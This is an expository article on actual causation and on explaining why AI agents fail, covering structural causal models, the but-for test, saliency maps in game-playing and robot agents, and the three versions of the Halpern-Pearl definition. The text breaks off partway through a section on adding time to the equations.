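# Actual causation and the explanation of AI agents' failures

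## What is being asked when someone asks why an agent failed?

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and what brought it about. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have all tried to define it, because people rely on it when they want to know why something went wrong on a particular occasion. A growing number of these cases involve AI agents, which are programs that repeatedly observe their surroundings and act on them to reach a goal. An agent may take hundreds of steps before it fails, and the step that caused the failure may come long before anyone notices a problem.

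A small invented case shows most of the difficulty. A delivery robot drives a one-way route, so it can't turn back. It passes a charger at step 2 without stopping, and a key at step 4 without picking it up. At step 8 its battery dies, and the delivery fails. If the battery had lasted, the robot would have got stuck at step 10 instead, at a locked door that the key would have opened. Most people would say that the robot failed because its battery died, and that the battery died because the robot skipped the charger. This explanation seems plainly right, but it fails the simplest test of causation.

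### The robot in equations

The whole sequence from the start to the dead battery is a *run*, also called a trajectory, rollout or trace. A *step* is one observation and the action the agent takes in response. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed, and it may involve chance. Suppose this robot tosses a fair coin at the charger and another at the key, and stops at each only if the coin lands heads. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the probability of a run as the product of the chance of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the chance of each state and reward that follows. Only the coins are uncertain here, so a run in which the robot skips both stops has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

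A *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come at a given step. *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) gives the usual formula, V(s) = E[Σ γⁱrᵢ | s₀ = s], where rᵢ is the reward i steps later, γ is a discount on later rewards, and E is an average over the runs that the policy might produce from state s. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing and nothing otherwise, and we ignore the discount, the value at the start is 1/4, because the robot finishes only when both coins land heads. This value describes what tends to happen to the robot rather than what happened on this run.

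For that, the theory of actual causation uses a *structural causal model*: a set of variables, joined by equations that say how each is set by others. Let S = 1 if the robot skips the charger and N = 1 if it skips the key. Let B stand for battery death, L for being stopped at the door, and F for failure. Then:

- B = S
- L = (not B) and N
- F = B or L

Under the second equation, the door can stop the robot only if the battery is still alive when the robot gets there. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, compare the equals sign to an assignment in a computer program: the right side sets the left, never the reverse. The coins set S and N from outside the model, and the values of such background variables make up the *context*. Here both coins landed tails, so S = 1 and N = 1, and the equations give B = 1, L = 0 and F = 1.

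An *intervention* replaces one equation with a fixed value and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a technician fits a fresh battery at step 7. This replaces the equation B = S with B = 0, and the change can affect only variables that depend on B. L becomes 1 and F stays 1. S is also still 1, because a new battery at step 7 doesn't mean that the robot charged at step 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes the same point with a gas grill. Someone who sets the flame by hand changes how the meat cooks but not the position of the gas knob.

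Halpern and Hitchcock argue that it isn't circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal equations, because the equations cover every possible intervention regardless of what actually happened. The robot's three equations are just as true of a run in which it charged, took the key and finished. What caused this failure depends on the context as well as the equations. They concede a subjective element, since someone has to pick the variables, but once that is done the world determines which equations are correct. For example, one could drop B and L and write F = S or N. This model gives the right outcome for all four combinations of S and N, but it leaves out the reason for treating the charger and the key differently.

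Nobody can write out equations like these for a large neural network. In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem for a simulated self-driving car by treating its controller as a black box. They remove obstacles from the track, rerun the simulation and check whether the same crash follows. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) models a language-model agent's run in the same structural form and treats the agent's steps as the places to intervene.

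### One failure or failures in general

In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) distinguishes *type causality*, which concerns general tendencies ("smoking causes lung cancer"), from *actual causality*, which concerns specific cases ("David's smoking caused his cancer last year"). Elimelech and colleagues describe type causality as forward-looking, based on statistics and used for prediction, and argue that it is unsuited to explaining one specific and possibly rare failure.

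The robot shows how far apart the two can be. Over many runs with the coin-tossing policy, three in four fail. Skipping the charger raises the chance of failure from 1/2 to 1. Skipping the key also raises it from 1/2 to 1. An engineer with a log of ten thousand runs, listing only the two choices and the final result, would find the two omissions exactly equal, and would be right to fix both in the next version. But on this run the robot never reached the door, and the missing key played no part. No amount of data of that sort would reveal this. (A saliency map, a picture of which parts of one input most affect one output of a network, has a different limit, since it concerns a single moment of the run.)

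### The but-for test

By the oldest test for an actual cause, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes this as by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. In the model, an event is a *but-for cause* of the failure if both occurred and some intervention on that event alone makes F = 0. With two choices, there are only four runs to check.

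| Charger | Key | Battery dies (B) | Stopped at door (L) | Fails (F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skipped | skipped | 1 | 0 | 1 (what happened) |
| used | skipped | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| skipped | taken | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| used | taken | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither omission passes the test, because the door would have stopped the robot if it had charged, and the battery would still have died if it had taken the key. The battery's death also fails the test, since with a fresh battery the robot would still have been stopped by the door two steps later. Taken literally, the test implies that none of the events leading up to the failure caused it.

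The but-for test's fault is that it misses some causes, as Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. When an event does pass the test, it is hard to see how it could fail to be a cause. Consistent with this, Halpern proves that any single event that passes also counts as a cause under all three versions of the definition that he and Judea Pearl developed.

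The robot's case has the same structure as a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. In Halpern's equations for this example, Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's hits if he throws and hers doesn't hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. The robot's equations are the same, with the charger in place of Suzy and the key in place of Billy.

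Philosophers call this *preemption*. Two routes could each have led to the outcome, but only one operated, and it blocked the other. In *overdetermination* both routes operate and each is enough by itself, as when two hunters shoot a man at the same instant. The robot would be a case of overdetermination if its battery died just as it reached the locked door. The equation for L would then be L = N, without the "not B". The but-for test fails in both situations but needs a different repair in each, because intuitively both hunters killed the man, while Billy didn't break the bottle.

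The border between the two isn't always clear. Dyrkolbotn imagines that Julie gives Bob a full lethal dose of poison while Jane gives him half a dose. Jane may have contributed to his death, or Julie's dose may have preempted hers. Jane counts as a cause under the two earlier versions of the definition but not under Halpern's 2015 version. Dyrkolbotn proposes calling a possible cause preempted only when there is independent evidence that it was. There is such evidence for the robot, because the record of the run shows that it stopped at step 8, two steps short of the door.

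Philosophers also distinguish early from late preemption, and the robot is a late case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), the backup route in early preemption is cut off before the outcome. From then on the outcome depends on the remaining route, so a chain of but-for links can connect cause and effect. David Lewis, who wrote the best-known counterfactual theory of causation, relied on such chains. In the robot's case the last link is missing. The battery's death depends on the robot skipping the charger, but the failure doesn't depend on the battery's death, because the door could still have caused the failure until the moment the robot stopped.

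If we counted failures at different times as different failures, the skipped charger would pass the test, but so would too many other things. The robot failed at step 8, and if it had charged, it would have failed at step 10, which would count as a different failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) records why Lewis rejected this approach. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner changes the time of death, so dinner becomes a cause of death. Similarly, a headwind that drained the battery at step 8 instead of step 9 would become a cause of the robot's failure, as would anything else that slightly changed when it failed.

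*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) mends the test differently, by taking out the preempted actions along with the suspected cause before checking whether the effect still follows. For the robot this means supplying both the charge and the key, and the failure does go away. But the check only confirms a verdict that someone has already reached, since it needs to know beforehand which of the two omissions was the preempted one. (The Halpern-Pearl definition reaches the usual verdict, the charger and not the key, without being told.)

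Both of the robot's mistakes are omissions, which raises another problem. The legal entry says it is conceptually impossible for one omission to preempt another, and some philosophers go further and deny that omissions cause anything. The robot example mostly avoids this problem, because the battery's death, which cuts off the locked door, is an event, and "skipped the charger" can be redescribed as "drove on at step 2". Structural equations also don't distinguish omissions from events, since S = 1 is just the value of a variable. But someone who holds the strict view of omissions will not accept skipping the charger as a cause merely because the equations allow it.

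### Three questions behind one word

Part of the confusion is that "Why did it fail?" can mean "what produced this failure?", "what change would have prevented it?" or "who or what is to blame?" The 2014 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* similarly distinguishes three uses of the word "cause": to predict and give recipes, to explain something that has already happened, and to fix responsibility.

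For the robot, the first two questions have different answers. Skipping the charger produced the failure by letting the battery die, but charging alone would not have saved the run. In the table, the robot succeeds only when it both charges and takes the key, so if an engineer fixes only the charging, the next robot will stop at the door. Any repair therefore has to address the missing key, even though it played no part in producing the failure.

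Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, base a method on this kind of gap. They distinguish what reproduces a failure from what avoids it, and argue that neither can be deduced from the other. Their main example is a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash on an otherwise empty track. A *necessary explanation* is a minimal set whose removal from the full track changes the outcome. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient, and so were 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone therefore did not change the outcome, but removing 1 and 3 together did.

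Asking what was sufficient for a failure, in this sense, is close to asking what produced it, but not quite the same. If the robot would otherwise charge and take the key, skipping either step is enough to make it fail. Yaacov and colleagues would separate the two omissions by treating crashes as the same outcome only when they involve the same obstacle. If battery death and the locked door likewise count as different outcomes, skipping the charger is sufficient on its own for the battery failure. It is also a necessary explanation of that failure, because charging prevents it, although the parcel still doesn't arrive. So anyone who asks what would have prevented a failure has to say whether they mean any failure or only this one.

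To test their method in practice, Yaacov and colleagues set the stricter goal of finding a similar scene in which the car passes. They first looked for necessary explanations and then moved only the obstacles in them. With 400 simulation runs per crash, and on the crashes that every method repaired, their repaired scenes were on average closer to the original than those of DeCaF, an earlier method, in 74 of 75 combinations of track and obstacle count. They were closer than those of random search in all 75. This is decent evidence that it is worth having a separate method for the prevention question, at least when the changes involve obstacles that can be moved independently. Changing one of an agent's steps, by contrast, often changes the steps after it.

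An agent can cause a failure without being to blame for it. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed audit system for groups of AI agents and robots, borrows four questions from the law of negligence: what duties were in force, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. Suppose the robot's instructions required it to collect the key and said nothing about charging. The robot then breached a duty by skipping the key, but this did not contribute to the failure. It failed because it skipped the charger, which it had no duty to use. Audita finds a party culpable only when that party's breach caused the harm, so the system would not find the robot culpable for either omission.

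The customer may still have a claim against somebody, but the robot's equations have no variable for legal responsibility. According to the 2014 legal entry, causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for being legally responsible for it. For example, employers are responsible for what their employees do, and owners for what their dangerous animals do. Also, only human beings and bodies such as companies and states can be responsible in modern law. If anyone has to pay for the parcel, it will be a person or a company, perhaps the operator whose instructions didn't mention the battery.

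## What can a saliency map of a single frame show, and what does it miss?

Engineers have no equations like the delivery robot's for a real neural network, so they often begin with the narrower question of which parts of the agent's input image affected what the network did. A saliency map marks those parts in colour. Researchers have made these maps for game-playing agents since the mid-2010s, and they now make them for robots that follow written instructions.

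### How the maps work

A saliency map explains one output of the network, usually the policy's score for an action or the value function's estimate. A *gradient map* shows, for each pixel xᵢ, the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the output f changes when that pixel changes slightly. The idea is old, but *STAR* (2026) still uses it. The robot's network predicts several actions at a time, so *STAR* averages them and maps how strongly each pixel influences the output in the direction of that average.

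Gradient maps are cheap and precisely defined, but people find them hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, put this down to the changes that a gradient picks out, which tend to turn a realistic image into an unrealistic one. They made *perturbation maps* instead. They blurred a small patch of the frame around a point (i, j) and measured how far the policy's scores moved:

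S(t, i, j) = ½ ‖π(I₁, …, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, I′ₜ)‖²

Here I₁ to Iₜ are the frames up to step t, I′ₜ is the newest frame with the patch blurred, and π stands for the scores of all the actions. Repeating this for each patch fills in the map, and replacing π with the value estimate gives a second map. The formula changes only the newest frame, even though the agents had a memory.

An *object map*, as described in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), shows how the network's estimate of the reward that would follow each action changes when a whole object is covered up. An *attention map* uses the weights with which some networks combine parts of their input. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect on the action, so *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each weight by the gradient of the chosen action's score.

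A more careful version of the gradient map, called *integrated gradients*, deals with the fact that a network's sensitivity can change as a signal grows. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, applied it to the value function of an agent that plays the video game CoinRun. Let A(x) be the activity of one hidden layer when the network receives frame x, and let F be the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The contribution of each part of the layer is

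A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα

where ⊙ multiplies component by component. In effect, the formula turns the layer's activity up from zero to its actual level and adds up what each component does to the value on the way. The contributions sum exactly to V(x) − F(0). Positive ones are "good news" about the agent's prospects, and negative ones are "bad news".

None of these formulas includes the outcome of the run. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that maps fitted to an agent's actions explain the neural network more than they explain the agent.

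In the delivery robot's case of preemption, a saliency map can be blank. Suppose the robot's camera frame at step 5 includes a battery gauge and a hook for the key. Let c = 1 if the robot has charged and k = 1 if it has the key. The robot finishes only if it has done both, so an accurate value function at this step is V = c × k. On the failed run, c and k are both 0. The derivatives of V with respect to c and k are k and c, so both are 0 and the gradient map is blank. Changing c or k alone also leaves V at 0, so a perturbation map is blank too, for the same reason that nothing passed the but-for test.

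Integrated gradients can do a little better. Starting from zero, it also gives a blank map, because V doesn't change. If we start from the successful state c = k = 1 and move in a straight line to the actual one, V falls by 1 and the formula assigns −½ to each omission. The method can't single out the charger, because V is symmetric in the charger and the key and doesn't represent the fact that the battery dies before the robot reaches the door.

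Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, make a more general objection to changing one patch at a time: it ignores the joint effect of several features. They train a second network to draw a separate map for each possible action, and they check each map by feeding the agent a frame that keeps only the marked regions. In Super Mario Bros their maps scored 95.9% for accuracy, against 16.9% for the method of Greydanus and colleagues. Their method better explains why the agent preferred one action to another in a given state, but it doesn't address whether that action later led to failure.

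### Three failures in CoinRun

Hilton and colleagues tried to explain their agent's failures in CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The coin is the only reward, so the value function estimates the chance of finishing, with a slight discount for delay. The agent failed about 1 level in 200. They gave it no memory so that they wouldn't have to display several frames at once, and painted its speed into a corner of each frame to make up for the missing memory.

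They then grouped the activity of one hidden layer into a handful of features and gave each its own colour. The features turned out to respond to things like coins, buzzsaws and enemies. They used this display to go through failed levels step by step, and they present three, which they describe as cherry-picked.

In one level, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent steered too far to the right, and the saw came back into view too late for the agent to avoid it. In another, the platform where the agent was going to land dropped below the bottom of the frame, and the agent didn't steer far enough to reach it. The remaining failure involved the "down" button, which cancels a jump if the agent presses it straight after "up" but also makes the agent step off a box. The agent pressed it while standing on a box and stepped down onto an enemy.

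In the buzzsaw case, even a better method of drawing saliency maps couldn't mark what killed the agent, because the frame doesn't show it. A second level could be identical except for having nothing behind the enemy. While the enemy covers that spot, both levels produce the same frame, so a network without memory gives the same outputs, and any map made from that frame and network is the same too. Yet steering right kills the agent only in the first level.

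A person can still work out what happened by looking at the frames in order and seeing that the saw is visible, then hidden, then visible again. But this explanation depends on two facts that the map doesn't show, which are that saws don't vanish when something passes in front of them and that this agent can't remember them.

Hilton and colleagues say that failures often result from the policy's lack of memory, and that an unlucky draw from its action probabilities commonly contributes. The enemy's position, the lack of memory and the draw are therefore all candidate causes of the same crash. To choose between them, one would have to replay the level with the enemy somewhere else or with a different draw. Their account is a convincing but untested hypothesis, because it is based on watching the run.

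The step down from the box is a different problem, because the harm came from the button's second effect rather than from a missing object. A map could show which parts of the frame raised the score for "down", but it couldn't show that effect, which is a rule of the game and not a property of the network.

### Evidence that the maps find something real

The maps do much better when the question is about the network's output itself. Hilton and colleagues searched for steps at which the value estimate differed sharply from what followed, and found two errors, each lasting one step, that they call hallucinations. In the first, the estimated chance of finishing jumped from 95% to 98%. The map traced this to a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, which had activated the coin feature. In the second, the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% because the agent's grey-blue figure,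 crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw feature.

Either explanation would be hard to guess without the maps. But neither error affected the agent's behaviour, so both also show that a striking feature in a map can contribute nothing to the outcome.

Their best evidence comes from editing the network. They changed the next layer's weights so that it no longer received the buzzsaw feature, then tested the agent on 10,000 levels. They did the same for the feature that detects enemies moving left.

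| Share of levels failed because of | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed | Original agent, invisible buzzsaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% | 32.20% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% | 0.05% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and left the others almost unchanged. This is hard to explain unless the feature shown in the map is one the agent uses to avoid saws. (Removing the enemy feature also raised failures from enemies moving right, but enemies can change direction.) When the saws were invisible, the agent hit them in 32.20% of levels (last column), so the edit took away only about two fifths of its ability to avoid them. The network must have other ways of detecting a saw, which the map didn't show.

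In the terms of the previous section, these percentages are evidence of type causality. They establish that losing the buzzsaw feature tends to cause crashes, but not what caused the crash on any particular level. In the level with the passing enemy, the feature was working properly but had no saw to respond to.

The method also works only if a person can recognise the agent's features. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but only 4% to 53% in agents trained on 100 levels. Hilton and colleagues call this scoring subjective and noisy, but the gap is large. They also warn that contributions can have the wrong sign. If coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, a network can add 1% to the value for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. In the second case,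 the map shows the wall lowering the value.

### Changing the picture and changing the game

People usually infer much more from a saliency map than it measures. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence for claims about agents, with 46 such claims in total. The papers treated the bright regions as the agent's focus in all 46 claims, and went on to explain the agent's behaviour in 40. Only 3 claims came with any further experiment.

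Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Strong agents often open a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. Greydanus and colleagues had seen the tunnel area light up in their saliency maps and stay bright until the tunnel was finished, and took this as a sign that the agent had entered a "tunneling mode". Atrey and colleagues reasoned that if an agent has learned to aim at tunnels, the bright region should follow the tunnel when it moves. They shifted the wall and its tunnel sideways. The tunnel became brighter in the map when it moved right and dimmer when it moved left. Moving the ball and paddle left as well didn't restore the pattern.

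This rules out the general claim that their agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. It doesn't show that the original map was wrong, because those pixels may well have affected that output in that frame. The agent may also have learned to aim at tunnels in certain places. The mistake was to read a general skill, or a goal, into a bright patch. (A bright coin would be similarly weak evidence that an agent is after the coin, given that some CoinRun agents have learned just to run right.)

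A second test, on the maze game Amidar, is more directly relevant to failure. The on-screen score was often as bright in the maps as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, ran it backwards or replaced it with random numbers. These changes affected how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early. The score stayed about as bright in the maps as before, so nearly the same map can accompany quite different outcomes.

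Part of the explanation is where each kind of change is made. A game keeps a hidden state, which includes the positions of the ball, the paddle and every brick, and draws each frame from it. The network receives only the frame. Saliency methods generally alter the frame after the game has drawn it. Blurring the ball in the frame doesn't change its position in the game, and the result may be a frame the game could never draw. If so, the network's reaction may reveal little about normal play. Atrey and colleagues instead used a version of the Atari games that let them change the state, and the game then drew the new frame.

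For the delivery robot, painting over the charger in the camera image at step 2 is very different from removing the charger from the route, and even more different from charging the battery. A saliency method would paint over the charger and record how the policy's scores changed but, unlike the robot's equations, it would not determine what happens in the remaining steps.

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are for exploring, and that explanations need other evidence. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that researchers still typically make maps for one agent in a few situations and judge them by eye. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a stricter check, which is to scramble the network's layers one after another and see whether the map changes, as it should. Passing this check shows that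 the map depends on what the network has learned, but a person could still misinterpret the map.

### Maps that reach back in time

For an agent with memory, a map of the current frame can't fully explain even a single action. Several recent methods address this. *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) follows the gradient back through the agent's memory and draws a map on each earlier frame to show how much that frame still affects the current decision. If the CoinRun agent had had a memory, such a map might have marked the buzzsaw in the frames before the enemy covered it, or shown that the memory had kept no trace of it.

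They tested agents on games in which the current frame holds everything that matters, so earlier frames should have no influence. In every game, and with every type of memory, frames from the first two thirds of the run still had a significant effect on the value estimates. When they added noise to one past frame, the agents' later preferences between actions shifted, sometimes enough to change the action the agents took. If a map marks an old and irrelevant frame, that frame may really be influencing the agent, and could even be part of the reason for a failure, so an overseer shouldn't assume that the map is faulty.

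Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, reduce the whole history to one number, the average distance that a policy looks back:

ρ̂ = Σₜ wₜ(T − t) / Σₜ wₜ

T is the last step in the window, and wₜ measures how sensitive later outputs are, on average, to the observation at step t. The measure was tested on a task in which the agent has to repeat what it saw exactly k steps earlier, so the measure should equal k. For one common type of memory network, it gave 8.4 steps when k was 1 and 12.2 when k was 10. It rises with the true distance but greatly overstates short distances. On the one-step task, that network performed best with a window of only two observations.

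An average can also point to the wrong step. Suppose the delivery robot had a memory, and at step 8 its network was equally sensitive to what the robot saw at steps 2 and 4. The average distance would be 5 steps back, which points to step 3, where nothing happened.

Yao and colleagues keep the individual frames. Their robots follow instructions such as walking past a pool table and stopping in front of a television. When a robot stops, the television may be visible only in an earlier view, so they compute saliency maps for the current and past views together. They also estimate which part of the instruction each view relates to, and give more weight to views that match the current part. Maps from different stages of a route were 57.4% similar on average with their method, compared with 96.8% with an older one.

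That drop is less impressive than it looks, because a method that weights views by stage is likely to produce maps that differ by stage. A better test is to hide the marked regions and measure how much less likely the chosen action becomes, compared with hiding random regions. On one set of routes, their maps scored 31.98 on this test, against 17.66 for the best older method. On another, the scores were much closer, at 28.46 and 27.83. They also used the maps to diagnose three wrong turns. In one, the robot should have gone through a doorway on its right but turned left, and the map showed it already responding to the hallway mentioned later in the instruction. As with CoinRun, though, they didn't correct the suspected fault and rerun the route.

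Other work uses the maps to detect failures as they happen. In robot arms, *VLA-Trace* (2026) found that attention moves from object to object as a task progresses, for example from the stove to the pot that belongs on it. *DTP* (2026) found more attention on irrelevant regions in failed runs than in successful ones. *OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses this sort of difference to detect failures. It compares the sequence of attention maps with the sequence from a successful run, allowing for differences in speed, and stops the robot if the two stay different for three seconds. Across four robot policies, it caught 87% to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs.

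The sequence matters here. An alarm based only on how much attention went to the objects named in the instruction caught as few as 40% of failures. But an alarm that compared the robot's movements in the same way, without attention maps, caught 72% to 100%. Most of the failures that the full alarm didn't catch were cases in which the robot attended to the right object and then physically missed it.

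An alarm can also work without finding the cause. *WorldGuide* (2026) trained a model to tell approaching failure from success using windows of 50 frames, and the model learned to put most weight on roughly the last 15 frames before the failure. For the delivery robot, the equivalent would be the steps when the battery was visibly running out. Those steps are a good basis for a warning, but the robot had passed the charger well before them.

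Even a perfect map from step 8 back to step 2 would trace only the influence that passed through the robot's network and memory. Skipping the charger affected the robot through its battery, so a robot that remembered nothing about the charger would have stopped in the same place.

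## How does the Halpern-Pearl definition pick out a cause?

The Halpern-Pearl definition uses the equations for the whole run, so we can use it to trace the effect of skipping the charger through the battery to the failure. It applies the but-for test but allows us to hold some other variables fixed. Skipping the charger fails the plain but-for test, but it passes if we hold fixed the fact that the door did not stop the robot.

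The hard part is limiting what we may hold fixed. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses the philosopher Stephen Yablo's argument that if we could hold any fact fixed, any event that occurred would be a cause of any outcome that occurred. For example, it is true of the failed run that the robot skipped the key if and only if it failed. If we hold that fact fixed, taking the key would have prevented the failure. The definition therefore lets us fix only the values of individual variables, and it also restricts which values we may fix.

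### The three conditions

Let M be the model, u the context, φ the outcome and X = x the candidate cause, which may involve several variables at once. (M, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context. [X ← x′]φ means that φ would be true after an intervention that set X to x′, and ¬ means "not". Every version of the definition has three conditions, and only the second differs between versions. The modified version, from 2015, is the simplest:

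- **AC1:** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2:** There is a set of variables W, with actual values w, and another value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ. If we change X and hold W at its actual values, the outcome does not occur.
- **AC3:** X is minimal. No smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

The setting W ← w is called the *contingency*. If W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. AC3 removes irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause. A choice of W, w and x′ that satisfies AC2 is called a *witness*, because anyone can check the causal claim by making those changes and solving the equations.

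For the robot, the equations were B = S, L = (not B) and N, and F = B or L. On the failed run, S, N, B and F were 1 and L was 0. To test whether skipping the charger was a cause, we hold L at 0 and change S to 0. The battery then survives, the door doesn't stop the robot, and F = 0, so skipping the charger is a cause. The battery's death is also a cause, because changing B to 0 while holding L at 0 also gives F = 0.

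Skipping the key is not a cause. If we set N to 0 and leave S alone, the battery still dies. We may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values, and none of those values (S = 1, B = 1, L = 0) keeps the robot running. Skipping the key isn't part of a larger cause either. Changing a larger set of variables would prevent the failure only if the set included S or B, and changing either of those is enough by itself when L is held at 0, so AC3 excludes N.

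The witness for the charger describes an odd run in which a robot without a key reaches a locked door and carries on. This run doesn't have to be possible, because its purpose is to disable the backup route so that we can see whether the route through the battery produced the outcome.

### Joint causes and sufficient causes

Halpern uses a forest fire to compare cases where two causes are both needed with cases where either is enough. Lightning strikes, an arsonist drops a match, and the forest burns. If the fire needed both, each passes the but-for test and is a cause under every version of the definition.

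If either the lightning or the dropped match was enough to start the fire, neither is a cause by itself under the modified definition. When we suppose there was no lightning, we can't also suppose the match wasn't dropped, because it actually was, and it still starts the fire. Changing both prevents the fire, so the lightning and the match together are a cause, and each is *part of a cause*. Under the two earlier versions of the definition, each is a cause by itself.

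Halpern remarks that the things we call causes in ordinary language often correspond to parts of causes in the modified version. He counts it as an advantage that this version gives different answers for the two kinds of fire. The price is that "is it a cause?" no longer has a simple yes or no answer in cases of overdetermination. (How much responsibility each part should bear is a further question.)

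### Why there are three versions

The original version, from 2001, allowed contingencies that never happened, such as the arsonist not dropping the match. It divided the variables into Z, which contains X and the route from X to the outcome, and W, which contains the rest. AC2 then had two parts:

- **AC2(a):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w]¬φ, for some values w, actual or not.
- **AC2(b):** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.

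Part (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency. Part (b) requires that the outcome still occur under that contingency when we return X to its actual value, even if we also return any of the variables on the route to theirs.

The rock-throwing case shows why part (b) is necessary. Both throws satisfy (a), because if either person doesn't throw, the bottle shatters only if the other does. Suzy's throw also satisfies (b), but Billy's doesn't. His rock did not hit the bottle, so when we remove Suzy's throw and return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0, the bottle stays whole even though he throws. With the modified version, we need only one step to show that Suzy's throw is a cause. If we hold "Billy's rock hits" at 0 and remove her throw, the bottle stays whole.

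Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the original version gets wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C loads and shoots his own. A's loading did not cause the death, but the original version counts it as a cause because, in a contingency where B shoots and C doesn't, the prisoner dies only if A loaded the gun.

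The updated version of 2005 repairs this by strengthening part (b):

- **AC2(b), updated:** (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z]φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z.

The outcome must now still occur when we apply only part of the contingency. If we stop C from shooting but don't change what B does, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading no longer counts as a cause.

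This repair also allowed a cause to consist of more than one event. Under the original version, a cause is always a single event, and Halpern and Pearl believed that this was still true of the updated one. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives a counterexample in which two scanners record a vote. Their readings together are a cause of the result, although neither is a cause alone.

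Other cases pushed Halpern towards the modified version. In Brad Weslake's example, a lamp is on when at least two of three switches are in the same position. The switches are at 1, −1 and −1, so the lamp is on because the second and third match. Under the updated version, the first switch is also a cause, because if the second had been at 1, the first would have matched it. In another example, a candidate wins an election by 17 votes to 2. Adding a third candidate for whom nobody votes makes the two people who voted for the loser causes of the winner's victory, because we can imagine enough of the winner's supporters switching to the new candidate. The modified version excludes both results by forbidding contingencies that didn't happen.

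| Event | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning, when the fire needed both | cause | cause | cause |
| Lightning, when either was enough | cause | cause | part of a cause |
| Suzy's throw | cause | cause | cause |
| Billy's throw | no | no | no |
| A loads the gun that B doesn't fire | cause | no | no |
| The lamp's unmatched switch | cause | cause | no |
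| Robot skips the charger | cause | cause | cause |
| Robot skips the key | no | no | no |

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier ones, so the modified version is the strictest. He says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the correct one, and he does not argue that this one is.

### Putting time into the equations

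"Billy's rock hits" is 0 because Suzy's rock has already hit, so one might object that the equations contain the answer from the start. Halpern and Pearl reply with a model in which the same two rules apply at every moment. If Tᵢ means that someone's throw arrives at time i, Hᵢ that a rock hits the bottle, and BSᵢ that the bottle is in pieces, then:

- Hᵢ = Tᵢ and not BSᵢ₋₁
- BSᵢ = BSᵢ₋₁ or Hᵢ

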